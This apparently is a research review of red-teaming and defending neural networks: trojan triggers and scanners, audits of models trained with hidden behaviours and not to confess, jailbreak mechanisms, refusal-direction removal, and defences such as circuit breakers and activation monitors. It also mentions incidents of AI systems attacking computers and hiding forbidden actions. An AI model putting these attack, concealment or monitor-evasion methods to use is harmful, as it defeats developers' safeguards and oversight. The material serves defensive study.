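Patches that made a classifier label bees as flies contained colourful balls. This suggested that the network treats a bee plus colourful balls as a fly, but the patches might also have worked through some pattern that people can't see. To check, the researchers pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". In the same way, they found that a blue object could make the classifier mistake an Indian elephant for an African one.

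Feature visualization largely missed both mistakes. When the team optimised images for the "fly" class, they saw little resembling a traffic light, and their images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". Feature visualization shows what the network associates with flies in general, much of which it also associates with bees. The attack searches for whatever changes the network's classification from bee to fly, so it can find a feature that matters only when the image already contains a bee.

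Casper and colleagues call their pasting experiments a proof of concept. They tried up to ten natural pictures for most attacks and showed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted picture worked best. They tested the generated patches more systematically, printing ten of the strongest and photographing each beside nine objects. The classifier's average confidence in the wrong class was 31%. In digital tests, ordinary pictures of the target class used as patches gave an average of only 0.24%.

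Two years later, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) automated the step from patch to natural picture. Their program generates patches, then searches 265,457 natural pictures for those that produce the most similar activations. It discards any picture for which the classifier's top ten predictions include the target class, tests 300 of the rest and keeps the best ten. It found working pictures for all nine pasting attacks that earlier researchers had designed by hand.

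The team then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the classifier tends to confuse. Of the 50,000 pictures it selected, 6.9% caused the intended mistake at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of pictures cut from photographs of the target class. So the selected pictures were about two-thirds as likely to work, even though the classifier didn't detect the target class in them. In about 19% of pairs, the best picture caused the mistake at least half the time. For unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic objects, only one picture in 1,000 did.

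Among other mistakes, it found that adding a cat to an image of an envelope could make the classifier label the envelope a carton, and that adding a young child to an image of a tandem bicycle could make it label the bicycle a tricycle. Nobody planted these flaws, and a person can understand them quickly.

### Twelve planted trojans

With natural flaws, nobody knows how many a method has missed. Casper and colleagues therefore planted 12 trojans in a classifier trained on ImageNet, by fine-tuning it on data in which a small share of the images had wrong labels:

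| Type (four of each) | Trigger | Example | Success on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted anywhere | A smiley makes any image a bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | Elephant skin makes any image ice cream | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork makes any image a cicada | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans each worked on only one class of photograph. A strawberry, for example, made the network classify a red wolf as a goose but did not do so for other subjects. The natural-feature trojans are probably the most realistic, because the researchers only changed the labels on photographs that already contained the object.

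They first tested 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier. They gave each method images that contained a patch trigger and measured how closely the highlighted area matched the patch. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines and does not use the classifier. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently, though five other methods did modestly better on average. Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how the output changes, so it is a simple form of intervention.

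The researchers next tested seven existing methods that synthesise inputs. Four were versions of feature visualization, one optimised the pixels of a patch, one was the 2021 generator method, and one, TABOR, was a security tool for reconstructing trojans. They also tested two methods of their own, a generator trained to produce many different patches and the automated search for natural pictures. Each method started from the wrong class and produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the best ten.

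They then recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For every trojan, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best single methods were the two patch generators, the search for natural pictures, and a version of feature visualization that targets the output class. Even with these, participants picked the right trigger no more than half the time on average. Showing all the images together worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked on the style trojans.

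Methods derived from attacks generally did better, but TABOR was among the worst, perhaps because its designers built it for much smaller triggers. Visualising internal neurons helped less than visualising the output class. Casper and colleagues think this is partly because some of the neurons had little to do with the trigger.

The benchmark was easier in several ways than finding a real flaw. Participants saw the correct answer among the options, the methods were given each trojan's target class, and networks tend to learn planted associations especially strongly. The researchers also warn against dismissing a tool because it failed on 12 trojans.

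### Why a dataset can't reveal a missing trigger

Attribution methods had the further advantage of seeing the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have. Suppose a classifier's score for "cicada" is

s = c + 4t,

where c is the evidence for a cicada and t, from 0 to 1, is the evidence for a fork. If no photograph in the dataset contains a fork, then t is 0 and s equals c on every one of them. The classifier behaves exactly like one without the trojan. An attribution map can divide c among the things in a photograph, but it can't highlight a fork that isn't there.

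An optimiser can change the photograph. If it adds something slightly fork-like and t rises to 0.1, the score goes up by 0.4, so the search can continue in that direction. This advantage disappears if the network responds only to a complete fork, because then no small change raises the score. Text triggers often have this problem.

### Searching for triggers in text

Trying every phrase is impractical, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, start with a list of promising single tokens and extend them one token at a time. They look for phrases that cause many wrong classifications with unusually high confidence. They skip phrases whose activations resemble ordinary examples of the wrong class, because those phrases might actually belong to it. They report reliably recovering the true trigger phrases. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also found that a discrete search worked best.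 Some other methods could recover a one-token trigger, but its lead over them was particularly large for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

Both studies used language models as classifiers, where a researcher can treat each class in turn as the possible target. A chat model can produce any text, so the researcher may not know which behaviour to search for. Building a phrase token by token also fails if part of a trigger has no effect on its own, as with the longer passwords that EPO couldn't recover in Graham and colleagues' benchmark.

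Some trojans can be activated by only part of their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers note that an adversary could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

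Because searching a whole vocabulary takes too long, their scanner borrows a technique from attacks that extract private training data. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Models with trojans often reproduce examples from the data that planted the trojan, trigger included.
2. Collect the strings that recur most often in this text, and cut them into candidate triggers.
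3. Put each candidate before some ordinary questions and rank it by three internal signs. With a real trigger, the question's tokens pay little attention to the trigger's tokens, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's normal reply becomes unlikely.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. In one of these it found a working trigger that didn't resemble the planted one. It failed when the trigger was missing from the recurring strings or from the ten best candidates. These are strong results for a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance, though the final step used tests written for these two behaviours.

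The approach seems to depend on the trigger being a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger, and that sample wouldn't have set it off. The test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it may understate what the full scanner would find. But a trigger that can be expressed in thousands of ways gives the model no single phrase to memorise.

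An investigator who already has a suspicious output can try to find the input that produced it. The search method in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens, four times the rate of the next-best method. It also found six trojan triggers in a small demonstration.

### Optimising activations to find a trigger's meaning

When a trigger is an idea rather than a phrase, its exact wording matters less than the feature that represents it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that an investigator knows the unwanted reply but not what causes it. Their simplest method computes the gradient of the reply's probability with respect to the activations on ordinary prompts, then uses it to estimate which sparse autoencoder features would raise that probability most if added. This is the first-order estimate from attribution patching,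 applied to features that may not be active on any of the prompts. A stronger method optimises a steering vector made from a few features until the model gives the reply.

Both methods worked on simple trojans in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, and the two highest-scoring features were about fruit and harvests. Another trojan required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. The simpler method first found snow, then found fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

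They also ran a blind test. One researcher built a trojan and told another only its fixed reply, which criticised pseudoscience. The steering method turned up features for astrology and divine guidance, along with several irrelevant ones. The second researcher wrote prompts with different combinations of these ideas and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. This is a clear success on a planted flaw, although the reply gave a strong hint about the trigger.

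The methods failed on more realistic cases. The team trained one model on documents falsely stating that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, they found vectors that produced the warning, but they found no feature related to peanuts. They point out that someone could have just asked the model who should avoid bananas. A vector can cause the right reply without involving the idea that normally causes it, much as a GCG suffix can make a model comply without a readable reason.

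### Do these methods beat plain prompting?

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) recounts a 2025 auditing game in which investigators could recover a model's hidden objective with sparse autoencoders, while asking the model directly succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

A broader comparison is less favourable to interpretability tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, with 16 attempts for each set of tools. Some of the overall success rates were:

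| Tools available to the investigator | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model writing many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Supplying the opening of a reply is also a jailbreak technique, so in this comparison an attack beat plain prompting. The technique helped only when a second model generated many varied openings. Without the second model, the investigator often chose openings that the model being investigated would probably have written anyway.

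Tools that read activations helped on one group of models, raising average success from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. With sparse autoencoders, which highlighted features about regulation and criticism of government, the investigator detected one model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one. But the investigator found the same bias in 15 runs by using a helper model and supplying reply openings or text to continue.

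None of the activation-based tools detected that the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. When Sheshadri and colleagues had the model write the user's messages instead of its own, it repeatedly invented users from Anthropic. From these messages, the investigator identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. Like Microsoft's scanner, the technique gets a model to reveal its training data by changing whose turn it is to write.

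Sometimes a tool found good evidence that the investigator failed to use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, sparse autoencoders found features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. A better investigator would presumably do more with the same evidence. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

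None of the 13 set-ups used gradients to search for prompts, so *AuditBench* doesn't show whether EPO or a similar method would have found more. A related approach uses reinforcement learning to train an investigator model to write prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), this can find rare failures but takes a great deal of computing. For language models, there is good evidence that attack techniques find planted flaws, but much less evidence that optimising inputs finds flaws that varied prompting would miss. Other methods can also reveal unexpected flaws. For example, researchers tracing a failed jailbreak discovered that Claude mistakenly refused a harmless question.

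### Can one mechanism explain every jailbreak?

If each attack exploits a different flaw, finding one flaw does little to help find the others. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* provides evidence that attacks do differ in this way, because its probes predicted jailbreak success but did poorly on new kinds of attack. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested the probes on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using activations only from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

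The probes were right about new attempts by methods they had been trained on more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn during training. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Mistral, which had no explicit safety training, was an exception, with consistently better results.

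Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. If so, an explanation of how GCG suffixes work might not apply to role-play attacks, and a detector trained on existing attacks could miss new ones. Their finding fits the evidence from Llama-2-7B, where some attacks suppressed the refusal head and others did not weaken it.

However, a probe can fail on new attacks even if all attacks share a mechanism. Suppose one method succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, with equal numbers of attempts. A probe that only identified the method could predict success with 80% accuracy, but it would have no basis for predicting the success of a third. Success rates in the study did differ greatly between methods. On Mistral, the median was 26% and the highest was over 90%. A new method might also shift all the activations by a similar amount, so that the probe still ranked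 the attempts correctly but its threshold was in the wrong place.

The best objection to the paper's conclusion is that different attacks may take separate routes to the same late decision. The main probes averaged activations across all layers, which could hide a stage that exists in only a few of them. The paper acknowledges that there may be universal features its probes can't detect, and its own interventions hint at one. Pushing activations in the direction that a nonlinear probe associated with successful jailbreaks made models comply more often with plain harmful requests, and pushing them the other way made models comply less often. Ball and colleagues provide more direct evidence, having found that a direction from one class of jailbreaks can counteract other classes.

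A single mechanism is therefore still possible, but only as a final stage that the attacks share rather than a common cause. Understanding that stage could explain how a model comes to comply without explaining why a particular prompt works or predicting which prompt will work next.

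## Have the findings produced defences that work?

The findings have produced defences that are partly effective. Since 2024, researchers have used their knowledge of model internals to build defences that stop most attacks in standard tests, mainly on open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The defences do much worse against attackers who adapt to them, and some make models refuse harmless requests or follow instructions badly. Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers act on a model's internal states in the hope of stopping attacks that nobody has found yet, which could work if different jailbreaks converge on a shared late stage inside the model.

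### Latent adversarial training

A model that has gone through ordinary adversarial training may still fail on kinds of attack its developers didn't find. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations instead of its inputs. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into early layers f, which turn an input x into activations, and later layers g, which turn activations into an output. Training then solves

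min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The sum runs over the training examples, y is the desired output, and the loss L is high when the model makes y unlikely. The inner step follows the gradient to find the change δ, no longer than ε, that causes the worst behaviour. The outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well despite that change.

A prompt can cause bad behaviour only by producing activations that lead to it. The inner step can create such activations directly, even if nobody knows a prompt that would. Because activations are continuous, it also avoids the difficulties of searching over tokens. But no prompt could produce some of the altered activations, so the model may learn to resist threats that don't exist.

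This can make a model refuse too much. The toy model from earlier refuses when the two numbers in its activation add up to more than 6. A harmful prompt at (5, 5) has a sum of 10. A change of length 3 can lower the sum to about 5.8, so the model answers, and training could fix this by lowering the threshold to 5. But a change of length 5 can lower the sum to about 2.9. A threshold below that would make the model refuse a harmless prompt at (3, 1), which has a sum of 4, unless training also moved harmful and harmless activations further apart.

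Casper and colleagues first tested latent adversarial training on an image classifier with eight planted trojans. They retrained it on clean photographs, then tried 18 kinds of attack that they hadn't used in training. They measured the best available trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack. The improvement was 68% larger with latent adversarial training than with ordinary adversarial training, both for these attacks and for patch trojans, but only 1.5% larger for trojans triggered by natural objects. On a text classifier that looks for descriptions of injuries, the advantage was about 1%. In some set-ups, both kinds of training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan.

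Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner step a more specific goal. Instead of moving the model away from a good reply in any direction, their δ makes a particular harmful reply more likely. They changed activations at four layers of the model and combined this with similar attacks on the embeddings. These are their results for Llama-3-8B:

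| | Original model | Refusal training only | Refusal training plus attacks on embeddings and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the reply succeeds | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Score on MMLU exam | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies. Ordinary fine-tuning towards refusals and away from harmful replies, with no attacks on the activations, produced most of the improvement on the other two attacks. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of attacking activations from that of attacking embeddings.

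The full method took nine times as much computing as refusal training. This is modest compared with a rival method, which trained Llama 2 against fresh GCG suffixes and needed over 700 times as many passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama-3 models by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

Their Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) found much larger side effects when they applied latent adversarial training to four models in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They gave each model a safety score, where 100 means that no jailbreak produced anything harmful. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.5 to 99.8, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 84.5 to 17.4. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 53.3 to 79.5 and lost under four points on IFEval. The paper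 describes a single limit on the size of δ, and the toy example suggests that a limit suited to one model could be far too large for another.

### Circuit breakers

A model that has started a harmful answer often continues it, as Claude did with the initials prompt. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful text, so that the model couldn't complete the answer even if it had failed to refuse.

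They fine-tuned a copy of a model on two sets of text. On harmful text, the loss was

max(0, cosine similarity of a and a′),

where a is the original model's activation and a′ is the copy's activation on the same text. The loss falls to zero once the two are at a right angle, by which point the copy should no longer be in a state that helps it continue. On ordinary text, the loss was the distance ‖a − a′‖, which keeps the copy close to the original. Training began with all the weight on the first loss and ended with the two weighted equally.

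A model that refuses well rarely enters the states that this training needs to change, so the researchers removed the harmful requests from their examples and kept only the harmful replies. They needed a good sample of harmful outputs, but no examples of jailbreaks.

| Attack success | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
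| Supplying the start of the reply | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |

Scores for conversation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale. For comparison, a version of Mistral trained against GCG resisted that attack slightly better, with GCG succeeding 7.8% of the time, but PAIR still succeeded 59.9% of the time, and the model's conversation score was 6.0 instead of 7.5. This version also differed from the standard model in other ways, so the attacks it trained on may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results fit the idea that training on one attack teaches a model little about others.

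One of the ten tests let the attacker replace the prompt's embeddings with any vectors. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3, which are surprisingly low for an attacker with so much freedom. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) re-examined this result and concluded that the original paper may have overestimated the model's robustness. It notes that many earlier defences looked strong until someone attacked them more carefully, and that unusually high robustness is a reason for suspicion.

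Assogba and colleagues also had mixed results when they trained their own circuit breakers. Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing on ordinary tests, but its safety score rose by only 6.7 points. Gemma 2 9B's safety score rose by 31.2 points, but its IFEval score fell from 81.1 to 35.0. They also reported that fluency fell almost to zero on three of the four models, though this is less serious than it sounds because they measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are supposed to disrupt.

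### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

The defence that Assogba and colleagues propose leaves the model's weights alone and steers its activations, using a sparse autoencoder to choose the direction. They built it as follows:

1. Take a harmful request on its own, and the same request word for word inside a jailbreak.
2. Average each feature's strength over the request's tokens in both versions, and subtract one from the other.
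3. Use a statistical test to find features that shift consistently across 2,020 such pairs, and rank them.
4. While the model runs, add the average shift back to the top-ranked features.

The last step amounts to

h′ = h + α · (sum of Δ × d over the chosen features),

where h is the activation, Δ is a feature's average shift, d is the feature's direction in the decoder and α sets the strength. Everything in the brackets is fixed in advance, so the whole defence reduces to adding one vector. The autoencoder helps to choose that vector and isn't needed afterwards.

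The researchers learned the vector from five jailbreak templates and tested it on 12 jailbreaks, seven of them new. They compared it with ordinary steering, with a written reminder to behave responsibly, and with OpenAI's moderation service, which screened the prompts. Both steering methods had to keep every measure of ordinary performance within ten points of the original. The table gives the safety scores.

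| Model | No defence | Ordinary steering | Autoencoder steering | Reminder | Moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

Autoencoder steering beat ordinary steering on all four models, though only barely on Gemma 2 9B. But it lowered IFEval scores by 7 to 9 points, while the reminder hardly lowered them and worked better on Llama. The moderation service did best on every model, but the comparison is biased in its favour because the researchers didn't count how many harmless requests it would block.

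Autoencoder steering can protect a model better than the moderation service if the developer accepts a larger loss of performance. Under the PAIR attack, Llama's safety score was 17.3 without a defence and 36.0 with the moderation service. Autoencoder steering raised it to 32.0 within the ten-point limit on performance loss and to 66.7 when the limit was 25 points. Ordinary steering reached only 18.3 under either limit.

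The method also can't learn from a pure suffix attack. A suffix can't change the activations of the request before it, so the comparison in step 2 would show no difference. The vector might still help against suffixes, but none of the 13 attacks in the study was a GCG suffix.

The chosen features explain little. On Llama, automatic labels for the top 25 included music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. All 25 were weaker in a jailbreak than in the plain request, and only six were active in the jailbreak at all. This suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features rather than adding them, which fits the evidence on suppressed attention heads. Good results often required tens to hundreds of features, and the researchers deliberately ignored the labels when choosing features.

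A defence that relies on labelled features did worse. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) picked out 134 meaningful features in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and blocked any prompt that activated enough of them. Its best rule, which required eight of these features to be active on the same token, caught 78.8% of harmful prompts but also blocked 21.6% of safe ones, which is far too many for everyday use.

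### Making refusal harder to remove

When a model's weights are public, someone can remove its refusal direction instead of searching for a jailbreak. Two studies from 2026 tried to make the direction harder to remove, and both started from an account of what it is.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, asked why a single direction controls so many refusals. The proposed answer is that training examples tend to open in the same way, often with "I". At the last layer, the gradient for the first token of a refusal is

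gradient = (average output vector of the tokens the model predicts) − (output vector of the correct first token).

Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards the correct token's vector. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes in roughly the same direction. Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variation. For a set of first tokens, stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It equals 1 if all refusals start with "I", and 4 if they are split evenly among four openings. If half start with "I", it equals 2 no matter how the rest start.

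Labunets tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, by training copies of it to refuse 40 chemistry questions. Each copy learned refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. In copies with more varied first tokens, the activations behind refusal spread over more directions, and removing a single direction stopped fewer refusals.

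This is a good example of an explanation that predicts a defence, and the defence would be easy to add to normal training. The evidence is still limited because it comes from one small model and harmless questions, and the main experiments measured refusal rather than general ability. An attacker could also remove several directions, which Labunets didn't test.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, instead try to mislead the attacker. An attacker usually estimates the refusal direction by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They rewire a few little-used MLP neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a large signal at a right angle to the refusal direction. This decoy dominates the difference, so the attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal mostly intact.

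They prove a limit on how far the attacker's direction can overlap with refusal. For an attack that removes one direction, it is

overlap ≤ R / (D − S),

where D is the strength of the decoy in the difference between the averages, S is the strength of everything else, and R is the part of S that belongs to refusal. With a decoy of 20 and a refusal signal of 4 that makes up all the rest, the overlap is at most 4/16, or 0.25.

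However, the refusal signal can still be lost when the overlap is small. Suppose the harmless average is at (0, 0) and a harmful prompt is at (4, 20), with 4 units of refusal and 20 of decoy. The attacker's direction runs from the harmless average to the prompt. It overlaps only slightly with the refusal direction, but removing it moves the prompt to (0, 0), which erases the refusal signal along with the decoy.

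The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. On Llama-3-8B, randomly chosen decoys reduced the success rate of refusal removal only from 85.1% to 72.3%. The researchers then repeatedly simulated the attack and adjusted the decoys so that it changed the model's output as little as possible, which reduced the rate to 1.8%. The adjusted decoys lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.3 points and its conversation quality by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The attack's success rate also fell below 10% on models from five other families. An automated tool that edits the weights directly still succeeded 18% of the time on Llama-3, down from 88.7%.

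Muhamed and colleagues say each run takes two minutes on one graphics card, 30 to 450 times less than the trained defences they compared it with. This understates the total computing time, which was roughly an hour per model because they tried about 30 settings. The trained defences would need a search too, but the researchers tried only three to five settings for each of them on the five other model families. This may partly explain why circuit breakers nearly eliminated the attack on Llama-3 but left it succeeding 77.6% of the time on Qwen3 8B.

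### Attackers who know about the defence

The same study provides a rare comparison of several defences on one model, Llama-3-8B. The last column shows how many of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones the model answered:

| Defence | Refusal removal succeeds | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 27.7% | 55.1% | 94.8% |
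| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 3.8% | 32.1% | 95.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.6% | 20.8% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 1.7% | 37.5% | 91.6% |

All three defences work well against GCG but poorly against PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary prose. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that such prompts get past refusal through their meaning, without having to suppress a particular direction. The PAIR figures are several times higher than those Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B, both with and without circuit breakers. Changing the judge or the version of an attack can evidently affect a result as much as adding a defence does, so percentages from different papers aren't comparable.

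These tests mostly used attacks that were not adapted to the particular defence, so they measure how well it works before anyone has studied it. Attack algorithms optimise whatever score they are given, and an attacker who knows how a defence works can include it in that score. The tests of hijacking suppression did not use adapted attacks either.

Muhamed and colleagues tested a version of the defence with more varied decoys, designed for stronger attacks, against attackers who knew about the defence and could recompute their estimate over as many as eight rounds. Refusal removal succeeded up to 65% of the time, compared with 75% for circuit breakers and 58% for the best trained defence. None of the defences prevents refusal removal, though it takes more work when they are in place.

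Companies can also automate this kind of testing. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal in October. The company compared the system with bug bounties that tested its classifiers for biological weapons between April and September. A developer can run such a system again whenever a defence changes, which is difficult with hundreds of volunteers.

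### Monitors that read activations

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and monitor its activations for signs of a jailbreak. A linear probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, and a false alarm doesn't make the model itself less capable. Monitoring can also continue during the reply, which would have mattered for the initials prompt.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs monitors of this general kind in production, based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

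Researchers are interested in monitors that read activations partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Monitors that read only text will miss more as this continues. But optimised inputs can also evade monitors that read activations.

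### How much do the defences owe to explanations?

Of these defences, latent adversarial training depends least on an explanation of why jailbreaks work. It requires access to activations and gradients, and it draws on the general idea that activations represent concepts more compactly than text does. Researchers don't need to know in advance which activations matter, because the inner step of training finds them. Training against attacks may also change how features overlap inside a model (superposition), but the method wasn't designed around that.

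Circuit breakers rest on the slightly stronger claim that many attacks lead to the same harmful internal states. Zou and colleagues collected examples of harmful text and used them to fine-tune the model away from those states, without identifying the states or the components that produce them. They note that earlier attempts to work out the mechanism of harmful circuits and then remove them had proved insufficient.

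Autoencoder steering uses an interpretability tool but hardly depends on interpreting the autoencoder's features. The tool does seem to matter, because stronger steering no longer improved safety when Assogba and colleagues compared a request's tokens using ordinary activations instead of autoencoder features. But they chose features by a statistical test, and the features' labels would have been a poor guide.

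The two defences for the refusal direction draw most on the findings. Labunets used an account of how the direction forms to make a prediction about training data, and Muhamed and colleagues needed to know what the direction does and how attackers find it. But random decoys performed poorly, which shows that most of the decoys' benefit came from optimisation. Explanations have helped researchers decide where to intervene, but training or optimisation has usually determined exactly what to change.

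This experience fits how two leading interpretability teams now choose their work. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. The team would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those where its skills gave it an advantage, and judge progress by experiment. Casper had argued for a similar standard, that researchers must show a method works on a useful task.

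Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey, its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Some of that work began with incidents such as AI systems attacking real computers and trying to hide forbidden actions. The team still does some basic research into how models think and how they generalise from training.

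## What risks does the overlap create, and how should findings be published?

Research that shows developers where to defend a model can also show attackers where to target it. Muhamed and colleagues could disguise the refusal direction only because they knew how attackers look for it, and attackers and defenders read the same papers. The harm a publication might do depends largely on who has the access needed to use its findings and whether developers can still fix the model after publication.

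### Who can use which findings

One risk is that a finding can give attackers a better objective, because an account of what happens inside a model just before it complies suggests what an attack algorithm should aim for. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) describes interpretability-guided prompt attacks on small open models that succeeded more often than GCG, though the prompts transferred very poorly to other models. Running such a search requires the weights of some model, but anyone can paste the resulting prompt into a chat window, so the risk to other models depends on how well the prompt transfers.

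A company that hosts its own model can respond to such a prompt after release. According to the security news aggregator ThreatCluster, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and the US Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic restored the model on July 1, after a 19-day suspension, with a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the method. Such a classifier screens prompts regardless of how attackers found them, so it could also be used against attacks guided by interpretability.

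Developers are much less able to repair the damage when someone removes refusal from a model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this without a new search for each request, and can share the modified model with people who couldn't have made it themselves. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point pointed out in July 2026 that nobody can recall an open-weight model. The developer can release a better-defended version, but the old copies keep working.

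Such models are already common. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye et al., 2026) reports more than 9,000 publicly shared models whose creators say they have removed refusal. Some people use these models for safety research, so the count isn't a measure of misuse. The models also put whoever downloads them at risk, because the person who removed refusal could have planted a trojan at the same time. Harabor and colleagues tried to disable trojans in 16 models by steering, but found no single adjustment that worked across a whole model family without breaking the model.

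The risks are greater when a model can act as well as talk. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) found that removing refusal also worked on agents built on four open-weight model families, reducing refusal rates from 29–85% to 0–3%.

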